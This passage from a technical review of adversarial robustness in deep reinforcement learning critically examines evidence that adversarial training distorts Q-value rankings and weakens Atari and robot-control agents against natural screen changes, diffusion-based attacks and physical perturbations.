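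At first, the penalty pushes "stay" down. When "stay" falls below 4.7, "right" becomes the strongest rival, and the penalty starts pushing "right" down as well. The two actions end up at the same value $v$, where the upward pull of the ordinary loss balances the penalty:

$$0.02\,(4.9 - v) + 0.02\,(4.7 - v) = 0.01, \qquad v = 4.55.$$

| Action | Q-value without the penalty | Q-value with the penalty |
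|---|---|---|
| Left | 5.0 | 5.01 |
| Stay | 4.9 | 4.55 |
| Right | 4.7 | 4.55 |

The agent still goes left, so its play doesn't change. The action gap has grown from 0.1 to 0.46, but the difference between the two rejected actions has disappeared, and tiny errors now decide which of them ranks second. (The calculation holds the targets fixed, ignores the perturbation and treats each Q-value as a free number, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a real network.)

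Korkmaz also proves, in *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, that values that put the rejected actions in the wrong order can have a lower total loss than the correct values. The proof uses a linear policy with two states and three actions. For example, the correct values in one state can be 1, 0.12 and 0.10, and the distorted values 1.10, 0.108 and 0.11. The best action still ranks first, with a value 10% too high, but the other two swap places.

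With a discount factor of 0.99 and a budget of 0.1, this distortion adds 0.007 to the ordinary loss and reduces the penalty by 0.19. The proof gives the penalty a weight of 1, so the distortion lowers the total loss. At a weight of 0.01, which is in the range that Zhang and colleagues used, the weighted penalty falls by only 0.002, so the distortion raises the total loss. But the proof also counts all three actions equally in the ordinary loss. If the agent takes each rejected action on only one visit in 50, the distortion adds only 0.0004 to the ordinary loss, so it lowers the total loss even at a penalty weight of 0.01.

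Korkmaz also leaves out the penalty's floor, $-c$. The floor would make no difference here with the margin $c = 1$ that Oikarinen and colleagues give, but if $c$ were below 0.74, the correct values would already put the penalty at its floor, and distorting them would gain nothing. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* calls $c$ only "a small positive constant". So the proof shows an incentive to distort the values, but the strength of that incentive depends on the settings. It doesn't show that training ends at the distorted values.

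### Other reasons for a larger drop

The 2021 experiment measures how much worse an agent performs when forced to take its second-choice action, and this drop can differ between two agents whose Q-values are equally accurate. Suppose the vanilla agent spends most of its time in states where the two best actions are worth 5.00 and 4.99, while the SA-DDQN agent often reaches states where they are worth 5.0 and 4.5. Forcing the second choice will reduce SA-DDQN's performance more, even if every Q-value is exactly right.

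Near-ties are likely in Atari because some actions do almost the same thing. RoadRunner, for example, has two actions that move the player directly left. If an agent ranks one first and the other second, taking the second instead of the first barely lowers its score.

The agents may also differ in how well they recover from a forced move. The move can put an agent in a situation it rarely met in training, and an agent that handles these situations badly will lose more points, whatever its Q-values were before the move.

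Forcing many second choices in one episode creates a further problem, because a Q-value measures the return from taking an action once and then following top choices. For example, an agent near a ledge might lose 1 point by stepping towards the edge, since it then steps back, and 2 points by standing still. The Q-values correctly rank the step above standing still. But two forced steps in a row send the agent over the edge, so when a high share of moves are forced, stepping does far more damage than standing still.

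The drop also depends only on how the Q-values rank the actions. Adding 100 to every Q-value would make the predictions inaccurate but wouldn't change the experiment's result.

### Second-ranked against lowest-ranked actions

In 2026, Korkmaz also forced the agent to take its lowest-ranked action in randomly chosen states. The table gives the normalised drop averaged over all shares of affected states from 0 to 1, which is the area under each curve.

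| Game | Second-ranked, vanilla | Second-ranked, adversarial | Lowest-ranked, vanilla | Lowest-ranked, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.191 | 0.449 | 0.398 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | 0.247 | 0.414 | 0.393 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.311 | 0.241 |

(Korkmaz doesn't name the adversarial method in this table. It is probably SA-DDQN, since the other methods have their own figures.)

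For the adversarially trained agent, the second-ranked action does more damage than the lowest-ranked one in all three games. This is better evidence of a bad ranking than the 2021 result because both measurements come from the same agent, so differences in clean score or general ability to recover can't easily explain it. The vanilla agent ranks the two actions correctly in BankHeist and RoadRunner, where the lowest-ranked one does more damage. In Freeway, the damage from its two actions differs by 0.009, which is within the standard errors, so the test can't show which does more.

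Repeated moves, as in the ledge example, could still produce a reversed order. But Korkmaz reports that in one comparison the lowest-ranked action did less damage whatever share of states it was forced in, including small shares, where forced moves rarely occur in a row. Repetition is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation.

Korkmaz says that adversarial training assigns random values to rejected actions, but this doesn't quite fit the results. If the ranking were random, the second-ranked and lowest-ranked actions should do about the same damage on average, as the tied actions would in the three-action example. A consistent reversal, with the second-ranked action doing more damage, needs a systematic cause. One possibility is that the same action ranks second in most states, so the effects of forcing it add up, while the lowest-ranked action varies and its effects partly cancel.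 In JamesBond, repeating one wrong action did more harm than taking a different wrong action each time. Counting which actions rank second and last would show whether the second-ranked action varies less here.

### The same pattern without a penalty on the gap

Korkmaz found the same pattern with a method that has no term for widening the action gap. CAR-DQN, which Korkmaz calls ORP, comes from *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*. For each remembered step, it reduces

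$$\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \Big| r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(\hat{s},a) \Big|,$$

with more weight on steps where this error is large. The Q-value of the action taken should match the ordinary target at every allowed observation $\hat{s}$. If the target is 5.0 and the Q-value ranges from 4.8 to 5.1 within the budget, the error is 0.2. Training closes that error whether or not another action is close behind.

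CAR-DQN still lost more than vanilla DDQN when taking its second-ranked actions, and less when taking its lowest-ranked ones. SA-DDQN's penalty can't be the cause of this result, so either adversarial training damages the ranking in another way or the comparison measures something other than damage to the ranking.

Longer training is one possible explanation for the difference between robust and vanilla agents. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning*, the robust agents started from a vanilla agent trained for 6 million steps and trained for another 4.5 million. When CAR-DQN used the convex solver, its share of random actions fell to 1%, which leaves few chances to correct the values of rejected actions. If Korkmaz's agents followed the same schedule, a vanilla agent trained for the extra 4.5 million steps would be a fairer baseline.

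Korkmaz found a similar pattern for RADIAL in RoadRunner. RADIAL's second-ranked action caused a much larger drop than vanilla DDQN's, while its lowest-ranked action caused a smaller drop than vanilla DDQN's. RADIAL's penalty could explain this, but so could its agents' extra training.

There is some independent evidence that the penalties interfere with learning. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* reports that clean scores tended to fall during robust training for SA-DDQN and the value-based version of WocaR-RL in BankHeist, and for RADIAL in RoadRunner. It attributes this to robustness objectives that diverge from the ordinary loss and lead the agent to learn worse actions. But this evidence concerns the actions the agents choose, not how they value the ones they reject, and the paper proposes a rival method.

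### Comparing a Q-value with the reward that follows

A direct test would save the game in state $s$, force action $a$ once, let the agent take its top action from then on, and record the discounted reward. The error is

$$Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\; a_0 = a,\; \text{top actions afterwards}\Big].$$

Suppose an agent gives its second-ranked action a Q-value of 4.5, and the discounted rewards after taking it average 4.9. The Q-value is then 0.4 too low. A researcher can restore the saved game and test every other action the same way. Testing both agents from the same saved states would keep differences in the states they visit from affecting the comparison. The errors would show whether each value is too high or too low, and whether the ranking is wrong. The rewards need the same scaling as in training, because Atari agents often learn from rewards clipped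 to between -1 and 1.

Korkmaz describes a similar test, in which the agent is forced to take one action in a random state and takes its top-ranked actions afterwards. The test checks whether lower-ranked actions cause larger drops in score. But the published curves and areas come from forcing actions in many states per episode, and even the single-action version compares scores with each other, not with the agent's predictions.

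A low training loss can't replace this test. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) explains that errors in a Q-value and its target can cancel. If every Q-value is 10 too high and the discount factor is 0.99, the target is 9.9 too high, so the loss reflects an error of only 0.1.

### Are the top action's values too high?

Korkmaz reports that adversarially trained agents give their top actions higher Q-values than vanilla agents do, despite similar scores, and interprets this as overestimation. SA-DDQN probably does overestimate, since Oikarinen and colleagues found inflated values in Freeway. But the difference between agents doesn't prove overestimation, because the vanilla agent's values could be too low. Two agents with the same score can also have different true values if one earns its points sooner or if reward clipping changes how much each point counts.

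Korkmaz found higher top Q-values for RADIAL too, which goes against Oikarinen and colleagues' claim that RADIAL doesn't bias the Q-values. Comparing RADIAL's Q-values with its rewards would show which is right.

Korkmaz also proves that, for some tasks, no linear policy can have both correct Q-values and the required robustness. In the proof's example, with a budget of 0.1, the correct values in one state are 0.01 and 0. Korkmaz makes the policy robust by changing them to 0.8 and 0.7, which makes the top value 80 times too high. But keeping the top value at 0.01 and lowering the other to -0.1 would also make the policy robust. A robust linear policy must therefore get some values wrong in this example, but it doesn't have to overestimate them. A neural network is more flexible than a linear policy, so it may not face the same conflict.

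Q-learning can overestimate action values even without an adversary. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) explains that taking the maximum over actions lets approximation errors build up into a bias. If three actions are all worth 5 and their estimates are 4.6, 5.0 and 5.4, the maximum is 5.4, which is 0.4 too high. Korkmaz writes that earlier researchers proposed widening the action gap to reduce this bias, but argues that widening should stop before it changes the order of the rejected actions.

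Adversarial training can also make value estimates too low. Wu and colleagues trained robot-control agents against an adversary that disturbs them, using two Q-networks and building each target from the lower estimate. They argue that the adversary makes the two networks disagree more, so the targets become too low. If one network estimates 10 and the other 6 for an action worth 8, the target uses 6. To correct this, they penalise disagreement between the networks. *UACER* (2025) uses a larger set of Q-networks for the same kind of training and claims more stable and accurate values. However, Wu and colleagues measure disagreement between the networks, and two networks can agree closely when both are wrong.

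## How does the policy respond to changes it was not trained against?

Adversarial training with a budget of 1/255 doesn't protect an Atari agent against a slightly tilted, shifted or brightened screen. Korkmaz also argues that vanilla agents are more robust to such natural changes than adversarially trained ones. That may be true for brightness, but SA-DDQN handles blur better than vanilla DDQN, and there is little evidence for most other changes.

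### Six simple changes to the screen

In the 2023 experiments, Korkmaz applied the same simple change to every frame of a game. None of the changes uses any information about the agent. These are the settings for BankHeist and Pong:

| Change | What it does | BankHeist | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | Multiplies each pixel by $\alpha$ and adds $\beta$ | $\alpha = 1.2$, $\beta = 40$ | $\alpha = 1.7$, $\beta = 40$ |
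| Median blur | Replaces each pixel with the median of the square around it | 5 × 5 pixels | 3 × 3 pixels |
| Rotation | Turns the frame about its centre | 1.4° | 3° |
| Shift | Moves the frame sideways and vertically | 1 and 1 pixels | 2 and 1 pixels |
| Perspective | Stretches the frame by moving its corners | Up to 1 pixel | Up to 3 pixels |
| Compression artefacts | Discards fine detail, as JPEG files do | Not listed | Not listed |

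On an 84 × 84 frame, a rotation of 1.4 degrees moves the middle of each edge by about one pixel and the corners by about one and a half. Even a one-pixel movement of a white object across a black background changes some inputs by the full range, which is 255 times SA-DDQN's training budget. The brightness setting in BankHeist turns a mid-grey pixel of 128 into 194, a change of 66 times the budget. In Riverraid, Korkmaz used $\alpha = 2.4$ and $\beta = -275$, which turns every pixel darker than about 115 black.

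The vanilla agents performed very badly under natural changes, which mostly did about as much damage as the Carlini–Wagner attack or more across five games. A rotation of 1.4 degrees cut the BankHeist agent's average score to 2 points, compared with 15 under the attack. In JamesBond, changing the brightness and contrast caused a normalised drop of 0.91, compared with 0.45 for the attack. The clearest exception was Riverraid, where compression caused a drop of 0.80 and the attack caused one of 0.93.

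### How visible are the changes?

To measure how different an altered frame looks, Korkmaz used LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). It compares the responses that two images produce inside an image-recognition network:

$$d(s,\hat{s}) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot \big(y^l_{hw}(s) - y^l_{hw}(\hat{s})\big) \big\|_2^2.$$

Here $y^l_{hw}(s)$ is the vector of layer $l$'s responses at position $(h,w)$, scaled to length 1. The fixed weights $w_l$ set how much each response counts, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width. Suppose a layer has four positions and all its weights are 1. If the responses at one position change from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the others stay the same, the squared difference at that position is $0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40$. The layer contributes the average over its four positions, which is $0.40/4 = 0.10$.

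Six changes in five games make 30 combinations, and in 27 of them the natural change had a smaller LPIPS distance than the Carlini–Wagner attack. In BankHeist, the distance was 0.052 for the rotation and 0.066 for the attack. In Pong, it was 0.10 for the rotation and 0.61 for the attack. (Korkmaz gives exactly the same rotation distance and standard error for Pong and TimePilot, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

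Korkmaz calls the natural changes imperceptible, but having a smaller LPIPS distance than the attack doesn't mean that people can't see them. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that people can easily see the 3-degree rotation in Pong. LPIPS may also be a poor measure of visibility in Atari frames, which look very different from photographs. Because it scales the network's responses to length 1, faint noise on a plain background could add a lot to the distance, which might explain why the attack's distance in Pong is so large.

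### The same settings for all three agents

Korkmaz then tested SA-DDQN and RADIAL with the settings from the tests on vanilla agents. The normalised drops were:

| Change | BankHeist: vanilla | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Pong: vanilla | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.0 | 0.962 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
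| Perspective | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.0 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.0 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.992 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Most of these drops are too close to 1 to rank the methods. If one agent collapses at a rotation of 0.3 degrees and another at 1.3 degrees, both will have a drop of 1.0 at 1.4 degrees.

Where SA-DDQN and the vanilla agent differ clearly, SA-DDQN does better. Blur in BankHeist barely lowers SA-DDQN's score but wipes out almost all of the vanilla agent's. In Pong, a drop of 0.805 from a clean score of 21 means losing by about 13 points instead of winning by 21. The vanilla agent's largest advantage is 0.038, for compression in Pong, where its drop has a standard error of 0.032.

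The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vanilla agents. Korkmaz had already used these settings to show how much natural changes hurt vanilla agents, and did not tune them against the adversarially trained ones. If Korkmaz chose settings at which the vanilla agents collapsed, an agent with different weaknesses would tend to look better.

### Turning the brightness up gradually

The claim that vanilla agents are more robust rests on a second experiment, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of changes in brightness, contrast, rotation and compression. Korkmaz plots the drop against the strength and reports that the vanilla agents did better over a wide range of strengths, but gives numbers in the text for only one case. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel caused a drop close to 1 for the adversarially trained agent and hardly affected the vanilla agent. Korkmaz doesn't name the game or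 the adversarial training method in the text.

*Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies*, a 2021 workshop paper by Korkmaz, compared DDQN with SA-DDQN under the same four changes, with ten episodes per result. In it, Korkmaz describes the 2023 paper as the full version, so the two are not independent evidence. The title is broader than the experiment, which tested agents on altered images of games they had already trained on. Korkmaz suggests that the problem could be more serious in a benchmark that generates new levels, but did not test this.

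On a scale from 0 to 255, an increase of 3.1 is only about three times the training budget. It may seem odd that an agent could resist every perturbation of 1/255 and then collapse when the whole screen gets very slightly brighter, but even a linear policy can behave this way. Suppose the top action leads by 0.1, and a change to the pixels reduces this lead by a weighted sum:

| Policy | Weights | Most that any change within 1/255 can remove | Removed by brightening by 3.1/255 | Removed by brightening by 20/255 |
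|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 500 pixels at 0.1, 500 at -0.1 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust | 10 pixels at 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.78 |

An attacker can easily change the vanilla policy's action by brightening half of the pixels and darkening the rest. Brightening all of them has no effect, because the positive and negative weights cancel out. The robust policy resists every attack within the budget, but its weights all have the same sign, so the effects of brightening all of the pixels add up.

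Uniform brightening is a perturbation at frequency zero, so the curves directly measure sensitivity to a low frequency, whereas the low-frequency shift that Korkmaz found in minimal perturbations is an indirect measure. If other groups reproduce the brightness result, it would be the best evidence so far that adversarial training makes policies more sensitive to low frequencies.

Tekgul and Marchal's fixed perturbations provide a partial check. In Pong, they began to hurt SA-DDQN at a budget between 0.01 and 0.02. A brightness increase of 3.1/255 is 0.012, so a collapse at that point is possible, but only if plain brightening is nearly as harmful as a perturbation designed for the agent. In Freeway, even a designed perturbation of 0.02 hardly lowered SA-DDQN's score, so a collapse at 0.012 would be very surprising.

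### A second group's results

Sun and colleagues tested four of the natural changes on vanilla DQN and SA-DDQN. The vanilla agents had clean scores of 21 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway. Their scores with altered frames were:

| Change | Pong, vanilla | Pong, SA-DDQN | Freeway, vanilla | Freeway, SA-DDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | -21 | 11 | 23 | 25 |
| Blur | -21 | -20 | 18 | 27 |
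| Rotation by 1° | -20 | -18 | 26.6 | 21 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | -21 | -21 | 26 | 24 |

With altered brightness and contrast, SA-DDQN wins its Pong games while the vanilla agent loses every point. The vanilla agent therefore isn't always more robust, even to the kind of change where Korkmaz's evidence is strongest. This doesn't refute Korkmaz's curves, since the test combines brightness with contrast at a single setting.

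Rotation in Freeway shows the opposite, which agrees with Korkmaz. For shifts in Freeway, the comparison depends on SA-DDQN's clean score. The vanilla agent lost 24% of its score. SA-DDQN lost 20% if its clean score was 30, as for Zhang and colleagues' convex version, or 29% if it was 33.9, as for their gradient version.

Sun and colleagues report no variation between runs for nearly all of these scores. The repeated games were probably identical, so each score may reflect only one game.

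Together, the two sets of tests favour SA-DDQN for blur and give some support to the vanilla agent for rotation. Their results for brightness conflict. For compression and for changes to contrast alone, only Korkmaz's curves favour the vanilla agent, and neither agent is clearly better for shifts and perspective. A fairer test would increase each change until the agent loses half of its clean score, then compare the strength of the change at that point over several training runs of each method.

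### Does spatial frequency explain the pattern?

Korkmaz's explanation is that adversarial training makes the policy more robust to high-frequency disturbances but more vulnerable to others. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) makes a related argument about image classifiers. Blur weakens edges and other fine detail, so a classifier that relies less on fine detail should handle blur better. Fog, haze and contrast changes act mainly on low frequencies, where robustness is harder to achieve.

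Yin and colleagues report that adversarial training helps classifiers with many kinds of blur but harms them in fog, and both results fit this argument. Under the most severe contrast change, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%, a much larger gap than for contrast changes overall.

This account fits SA-DDQN's success with blur in BankHeist well, but not RADIAL's failure. RADIAL also trains against small pixel changes, yet blur harms it as badly as it harms the vanilla agent. One possible reason is that Oikarinen and colleagues made their RADIAL agents by fine-tuning vanilla ones, which may have preserved the vanilla agents' reliance on fine detail. Training RADIAL from scratch and then evaluating it on blurred frames would test this.

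A bigger problem for the explanation is that Korkmaz classifies rotation and compression artefacts, like blur, as high-frequency changes. If adversarial training protected policies at high frequencies, SA-DDQN should beat the vanilla agent under rotation and compression, but the vanilla agent does better under both in Korkmaz's curves. Of the four changes in those curves, only brightness and contrast fit the explanation.

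A median blur can also remove an object. A 3 × 3 blur erases a bright object that covers four or fewer of the nine pixels, because the median is then a background value. Pong's ball is only a pixel or two across in an 84 × 84 frame, so the blur may well erase it. No policy could play properly if the ball were missing from the frame, which would explain why blur hurts all three agents badly in Pong. In BankHeist, SA-DDQN evidently doesn't need the detail that a 5 × 5 median removes.

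### Frames that show a different situation

Rotating or brightening a Pong frame leaves the ball in the same place relative to the paddles. Sun and colleagues designed SHIFT to change the situation a frame shows, for example by moving the ball or removing a pedestrian from a crossing. The attack uses a diffusion model, a neural network that generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in steps.

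The attacker first trains the diffusion model on ordinary play to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. During the attack, each step also pushes the generated frame $\hat{s}$ towards one that will make the agent act badly:

$$\hat{s} \leftarrow \hat{s} - \Gamma\, \nabla_{\hat{s}}\, Q\big(s, \pi(\hat{s})\big).$$

The agent chooses its action based on the false frame $\hat{s}$, while $Q$ gives the value of that action in the true state $s$. $\Gamma$ sets the strength of the attack. A second network, trained to reconstruct normal frames, helps keep the false frame realistic. The attack takes about 0.2 seconds per frame.

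SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true recent frames, so it can delete a pedestrian and leave the rest of the street unchanged. SHIFT-I generates each frame from the false frames the agent has already seen, so it can build a whole false episode in which the car has already passed the crossing.

The table gives the average scores over ten runs when SHIFT-O attacks every frame. AirSim is a driving simulator. DMBP is a defence that uses another diffusion model to try to recover the true frame before the agent sees it.

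| Agent | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DQN, no attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 13,500 | 40.3 |
| Vanilla DQN | -21.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 9.8 |
| SA-DDQN | -21.0 | 19.4 | 480 | 5.4 |
| WocaR-RL | -21.0 | 20.2 | 120 | 5.2 |
| CAR-DQN | -20.8 | 10.2 | 1,100 | 0.9 |
| DMBP | -14.0 | 22.0 | 240 | 20.8 |

Adversarial training gives no useful protection in Pong or RoadRunner. In AirSim, the adversarially trained agents score below the vanilla agent, although their clean scores may have been lower too.

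Freeway looks like an exception, but SA-DDQN and WocaR-RL may hold up there because they pay less attention to the cars. Their scores barely change between attacks. SA-DDQN scores 19.4 under SHIFT-O, 19.4 under SHIFT-I, and 19.6 when SHIFT-I attacks only a quarter of the frames. WocaR-RL scores 20.2, 20.2 and 20.8, while the vanilla agent's scores range from 1.2 to 12.2. An agent that kept moving up regardless of traffic would still cross the road fairly often, and SA-DDQN and WocaR-RL may be doing something close to that. Counting how often each agent chooses "up" would test this.

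SHIFT also shows a weakness of LPIPS. In Freeway, SHIFT-O's frames had an average LPIPS distance of 0.0008 from the true ones, compared with 0.0018 for projected gradient descent with a budget of 1/255 and 0.035 for a 1-degree rotation. Yet against the same diffusion-based defence, SHIFT-O cut the score the most, to 21.8, compared with 30.0 for the gradient attack and 27.2 for the rotation. LPIPS averages over the whole screen, so moving or deleting one small object barely changes the distance, even when the best action depends on that object.

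It isn't obvious that a policy should resist such an attack. If the frame convincingly shows an empty crossing, driving on is the right response, and a policy that braked anyway would also brake at crossings that really were empty. To detect the attack, the agent needs other evidence, such as its memory of a pedestrian who was there a moment ago. Sun and colleagues argue that no existing attack can change the meaning of a frame while keeping it consistent with earlier frames and close to the true state. SHIFT-O can make objects vanish abruptly, and SHIFT-I can drift so far from the true state that a single true frame would reveal it. A defence that checks each frame against the previous ones therefore has more evidence to use than a penalty on single frames.

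### Changing the environment itself

In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) changed the environment's starting state but kept the agent's observations accurate. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. In their experiments, one agent controls both cooks. An attacker may make up to three changes before the game starts, such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter. These changes could all happen in normal play and rarely get in the cooks' way.

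Wang and Liu compared an ordinary PPO agent that had extra training with three alternatives:

- RADIAL's version for PPO, with a budget that rose to 1/255.
- Diversified starts, where the agent trains in a mixture of normal and altered kitchens.
- Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), which first teaches a trained agent to act in altered kitchens much as it did in the normal one, then continues reinforcement learning in the same mixture.

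Averaging their scores over the six kitchen layouts gives:

| Training | Normal kitchen | Random changes | Chosen changes | Share kept under chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with extra training | 374 | 46 | 18 | 5% |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 | 18% |
| Diversified starts | 368 | 193 | 129 | 35% |
| BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 | 39% |

The ordinary agent loses nearly 90% of its score when a few objects appear in random places. RADIAL does better than the ordinary agent under chosen changes in five of the six layouts, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial training always makes agents more fragile outside the budget. But RADIAL scores a third lower than the ordinary agent in the normal kitchen, while diversified starts give much more protection and barely lower that score.

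RADIAL's gain is modest, but still larger than its training guaranteed. The agent receives the kitchen as a grid of numbers. If an onion on a counter changes an entry from 0 to 1, that change is 255 times the perturbation budget used in training.

### What a budget promises, and what wider training adds

Wang and Liu defend the existing methods by noting that they were designed for a different threat and so shouldn't be expected to resist this one. More generally, *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library and benchmark covering 17 robust reinforcement learning methods, separates errors in observations, actions, dynamics, timing and the appearance of a scene, and warns that robustness to one kind does not necessarily extend to the others. For example, an agent can fail on a rotated screen while its certificate for pixel changes of up to 1/255 remains valid, because the certificate doesn't cover rotation.

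This is a good answer to the complaint that adversarial training fails to help with rotation. It doesn't answer Korkmaz's stronger claim that adversarial training makes agents worse than vanilla ones. If that claim is right, the training does harm that can't be seen in the clean score. For example, if the brightness result holds up, adversarial training could protect a robot against adversarial changes of 1/255 but make it less tolerant of the change in brightness when a cloud passes.

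Training on a wider range of changes seems to help. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that image classifiers trained with models of natural variation, such as lighting, haze, snow and contrast, clearly outperformed both standard classifiers and those trained against small pixel changes. Wang and Liu's diversified starts and BAT are the equivalent for policies, but both were tested on the same kinds of change they were trained on.

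Sun and colleagues also tested DMBP on images from Pong. When trained only on normal frames, it scored 14.6 under a 1-degree rotation. After fine-tuning with random rotations and shifts, it scored 20 under a 3-degree rotation and 18.8 under a shift of two pixels along one axis and one along the other. The improvement came from the network that cleans up the frames, so these scores don't show that the policy itself would have learned to ignore rotation.

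SA-DDQN's penalty could cover natural changes directly, because the set $B(s)$ in Zhang and colleagues' framework can contain any observations, such as the frame rotated to every angle between -3 and 3 degrees. Finding the worst angle would be far easier than finding the worst pixel perturbation, since checking every 0.1 degrees requires only 61 angles. The designer would still have to know which changes to include and model them accurately, because training on a poor imitation can backfire, as it did with Yin and colleagues' fog-like noise.

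## How does behaviour change in control tasks and against opponents?

Adversarial training usually makes an agent better at handling the attacker it trained against. Some of the benefit carries over to other conditions, such as a heavier robot, but a newly trained attacker can often beat the agent again. Most of the attackers in this research push the robot, change its actions or play against it, rather than altering its observations.

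### A second learner that pushes the robot

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained two networks together. One controls a simulated robot, and the other, the adversary, applies forces to it. The two networks take turns learning and have opposite rewards. ATLA later used the same scheme with an adversary that alters the agent's observations instead of applying forces.

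Depending on the task, the adversary pushed on the foot of Hopper, both feet of Walker2d, the torso and both feet of HalfCheetah, the middle of a swimming robot, or a pole that a moving cart had to balance. Its pushes made physical sense. When the pole was already tilting, the adversary pushed it further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go faster to keep the pole up. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could have slowed down.

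The adversary's strength has to be set carefully. If the adversary can apply no force, RARL is the same as ordinary training, and if it can apply too much, it can always stop the robot from succeeding. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the adversary learns faster than the robot and destabilizes training with aggressive pushes.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 agents per task with RARL and 50 with plain TRPO as the baseline. With no adversary present, the RARL agents had higher average scores on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and the swimmer. RARL's best agent beat TRPO's best on Walker2d (5,854 against 5,418) and HalfCheetah (5,444 against 5,093), but was about level with it on Hopper (3,590 against 3,614) and the swimmer (354 against 358). On Hopper, RARL's higher average seems to come from fewer bad training runs.

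### Heavier robots and different floors

Pinto and colleagues hoped that an agent able to resist forces would also cope with errors in the simulator, such as a wrong mass. Newton's second law shows why this could work. Suppose a torso of mass $m$ has acceleration $a$ under gravity $g$ and a force $F$ from the joints. If its mass rises by $\Delta m$, then

$$(m+\Delta m)\,a = F + (m+\Delta m)\,g \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m\,a = F + m\,g + \Delta m\,(g-a).$$

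So, ignoring rotation, the heavier torso moves like the original one with an extra force of $\Delta m\,(g-a)$. For one extra kilogram at constant velocity, that is 9.8 newtons downwards. HalfCheetah's adversary can push on the torso, so a strong enough one could produce this force during training. Hopper's adversary can only push on the foot, so a heavier torso is less like what Hopper's policy encountered in training.

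Pinto and colleagues trained the agents with standard masses and friction, then tested them with different values. They report that RARL agents coped significantly better with changed mass on all four robots tested, and that agents trained without an adversary lost much of their reward when friction changed. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL also scored higher for most combinations of mass and friction. The results are shown in graphs, so the exact size of the benefit is hard to state.

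The friction test was fairly close to what Hopper had trained on, because its adversary had learned to reduce friction while the foot was on the ground. The mass test is better evidence of a general skill.

Two other papers suggest how to make such tests more demanding. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) found that standard reinforcement learning already coped with the smaller changes in mass and friction used in earlier work, so it had to use much larger ones. *Taming the Adversary* uses a baseline called domain randomisation, which varies the robot's physical properties at random during training. Domain randomisation needs no adversary, but it depends on choosing sensible ranges for those properties. If it gave the same protection as RARL, the benefit would come from varied training conditions rather than from the adversary.

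### Can taking turns teach the wrong lesson?

An agent that performs well against the adversary it trained with may still fail against a new one. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested this by freezing each trained agent and training a new adversary against it for 200 episodes. In the pole-balancing task, agents from two of the methods had learned to keep the pole up with an adversary present but failed against the new one. Pinto and colleagues also trained new adversaries against their frozen agents, and the RARL agents did better than the vanilla ones, although these adversaries applied the same kind of force as the ones in training.

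A small example shows how learning in turns can go wrong. Suppose a robot can lean left, lean right or crouch, and the attacker can push from either side. The robot's rewards are:

| Stance | Push from the left | Push from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Lean left | 10 | 2 |
| Lean right | 2 | 10 |
| Crouch | 7 | 7 |

The robot learns to lean left against an attacker that always pushes from the left. The attacker then switches sides, the reward falls to 2, and the robot learns to lean right. This cycle can repeat forever without the robot learning to crouch, because crouching is never the best response to an attacker that always pushes from the same side. If the robot faced both pushes equally often, leaning would earn 6 on average and crouching 7, so it would learn to crouch. Shorter turns would reduce the problem, since neither side would adapt fully before the other changed.

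### Does a robust robot walk differently?

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) introduced WocaR-RL, a method for training robust agents, in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*. They describe its Walker2d agent as lowering its body, while the PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg. They find the lowered gait more intuitive and suggest that the hopping may be a sign of overfitting to a particular attacker.

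This description is based on videos, not measurements. It compares two robust agents with each other, so it doesn't show how either one's gait differs from a vanilla agent's.

An odd gait isn't necessarily fragile either. On Walker2d, Andam and colleagues' version of PA-ATLA held up far better under attack than their version of WocaR-RL. Their agents may have walked differently from the ones in the videos, but posture is still a risky way to judge robustness.

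The simulator already records what a proper comparison would need. One could compare average torso height, the share of time each foot spends on the ground, and how jerky the actions are:

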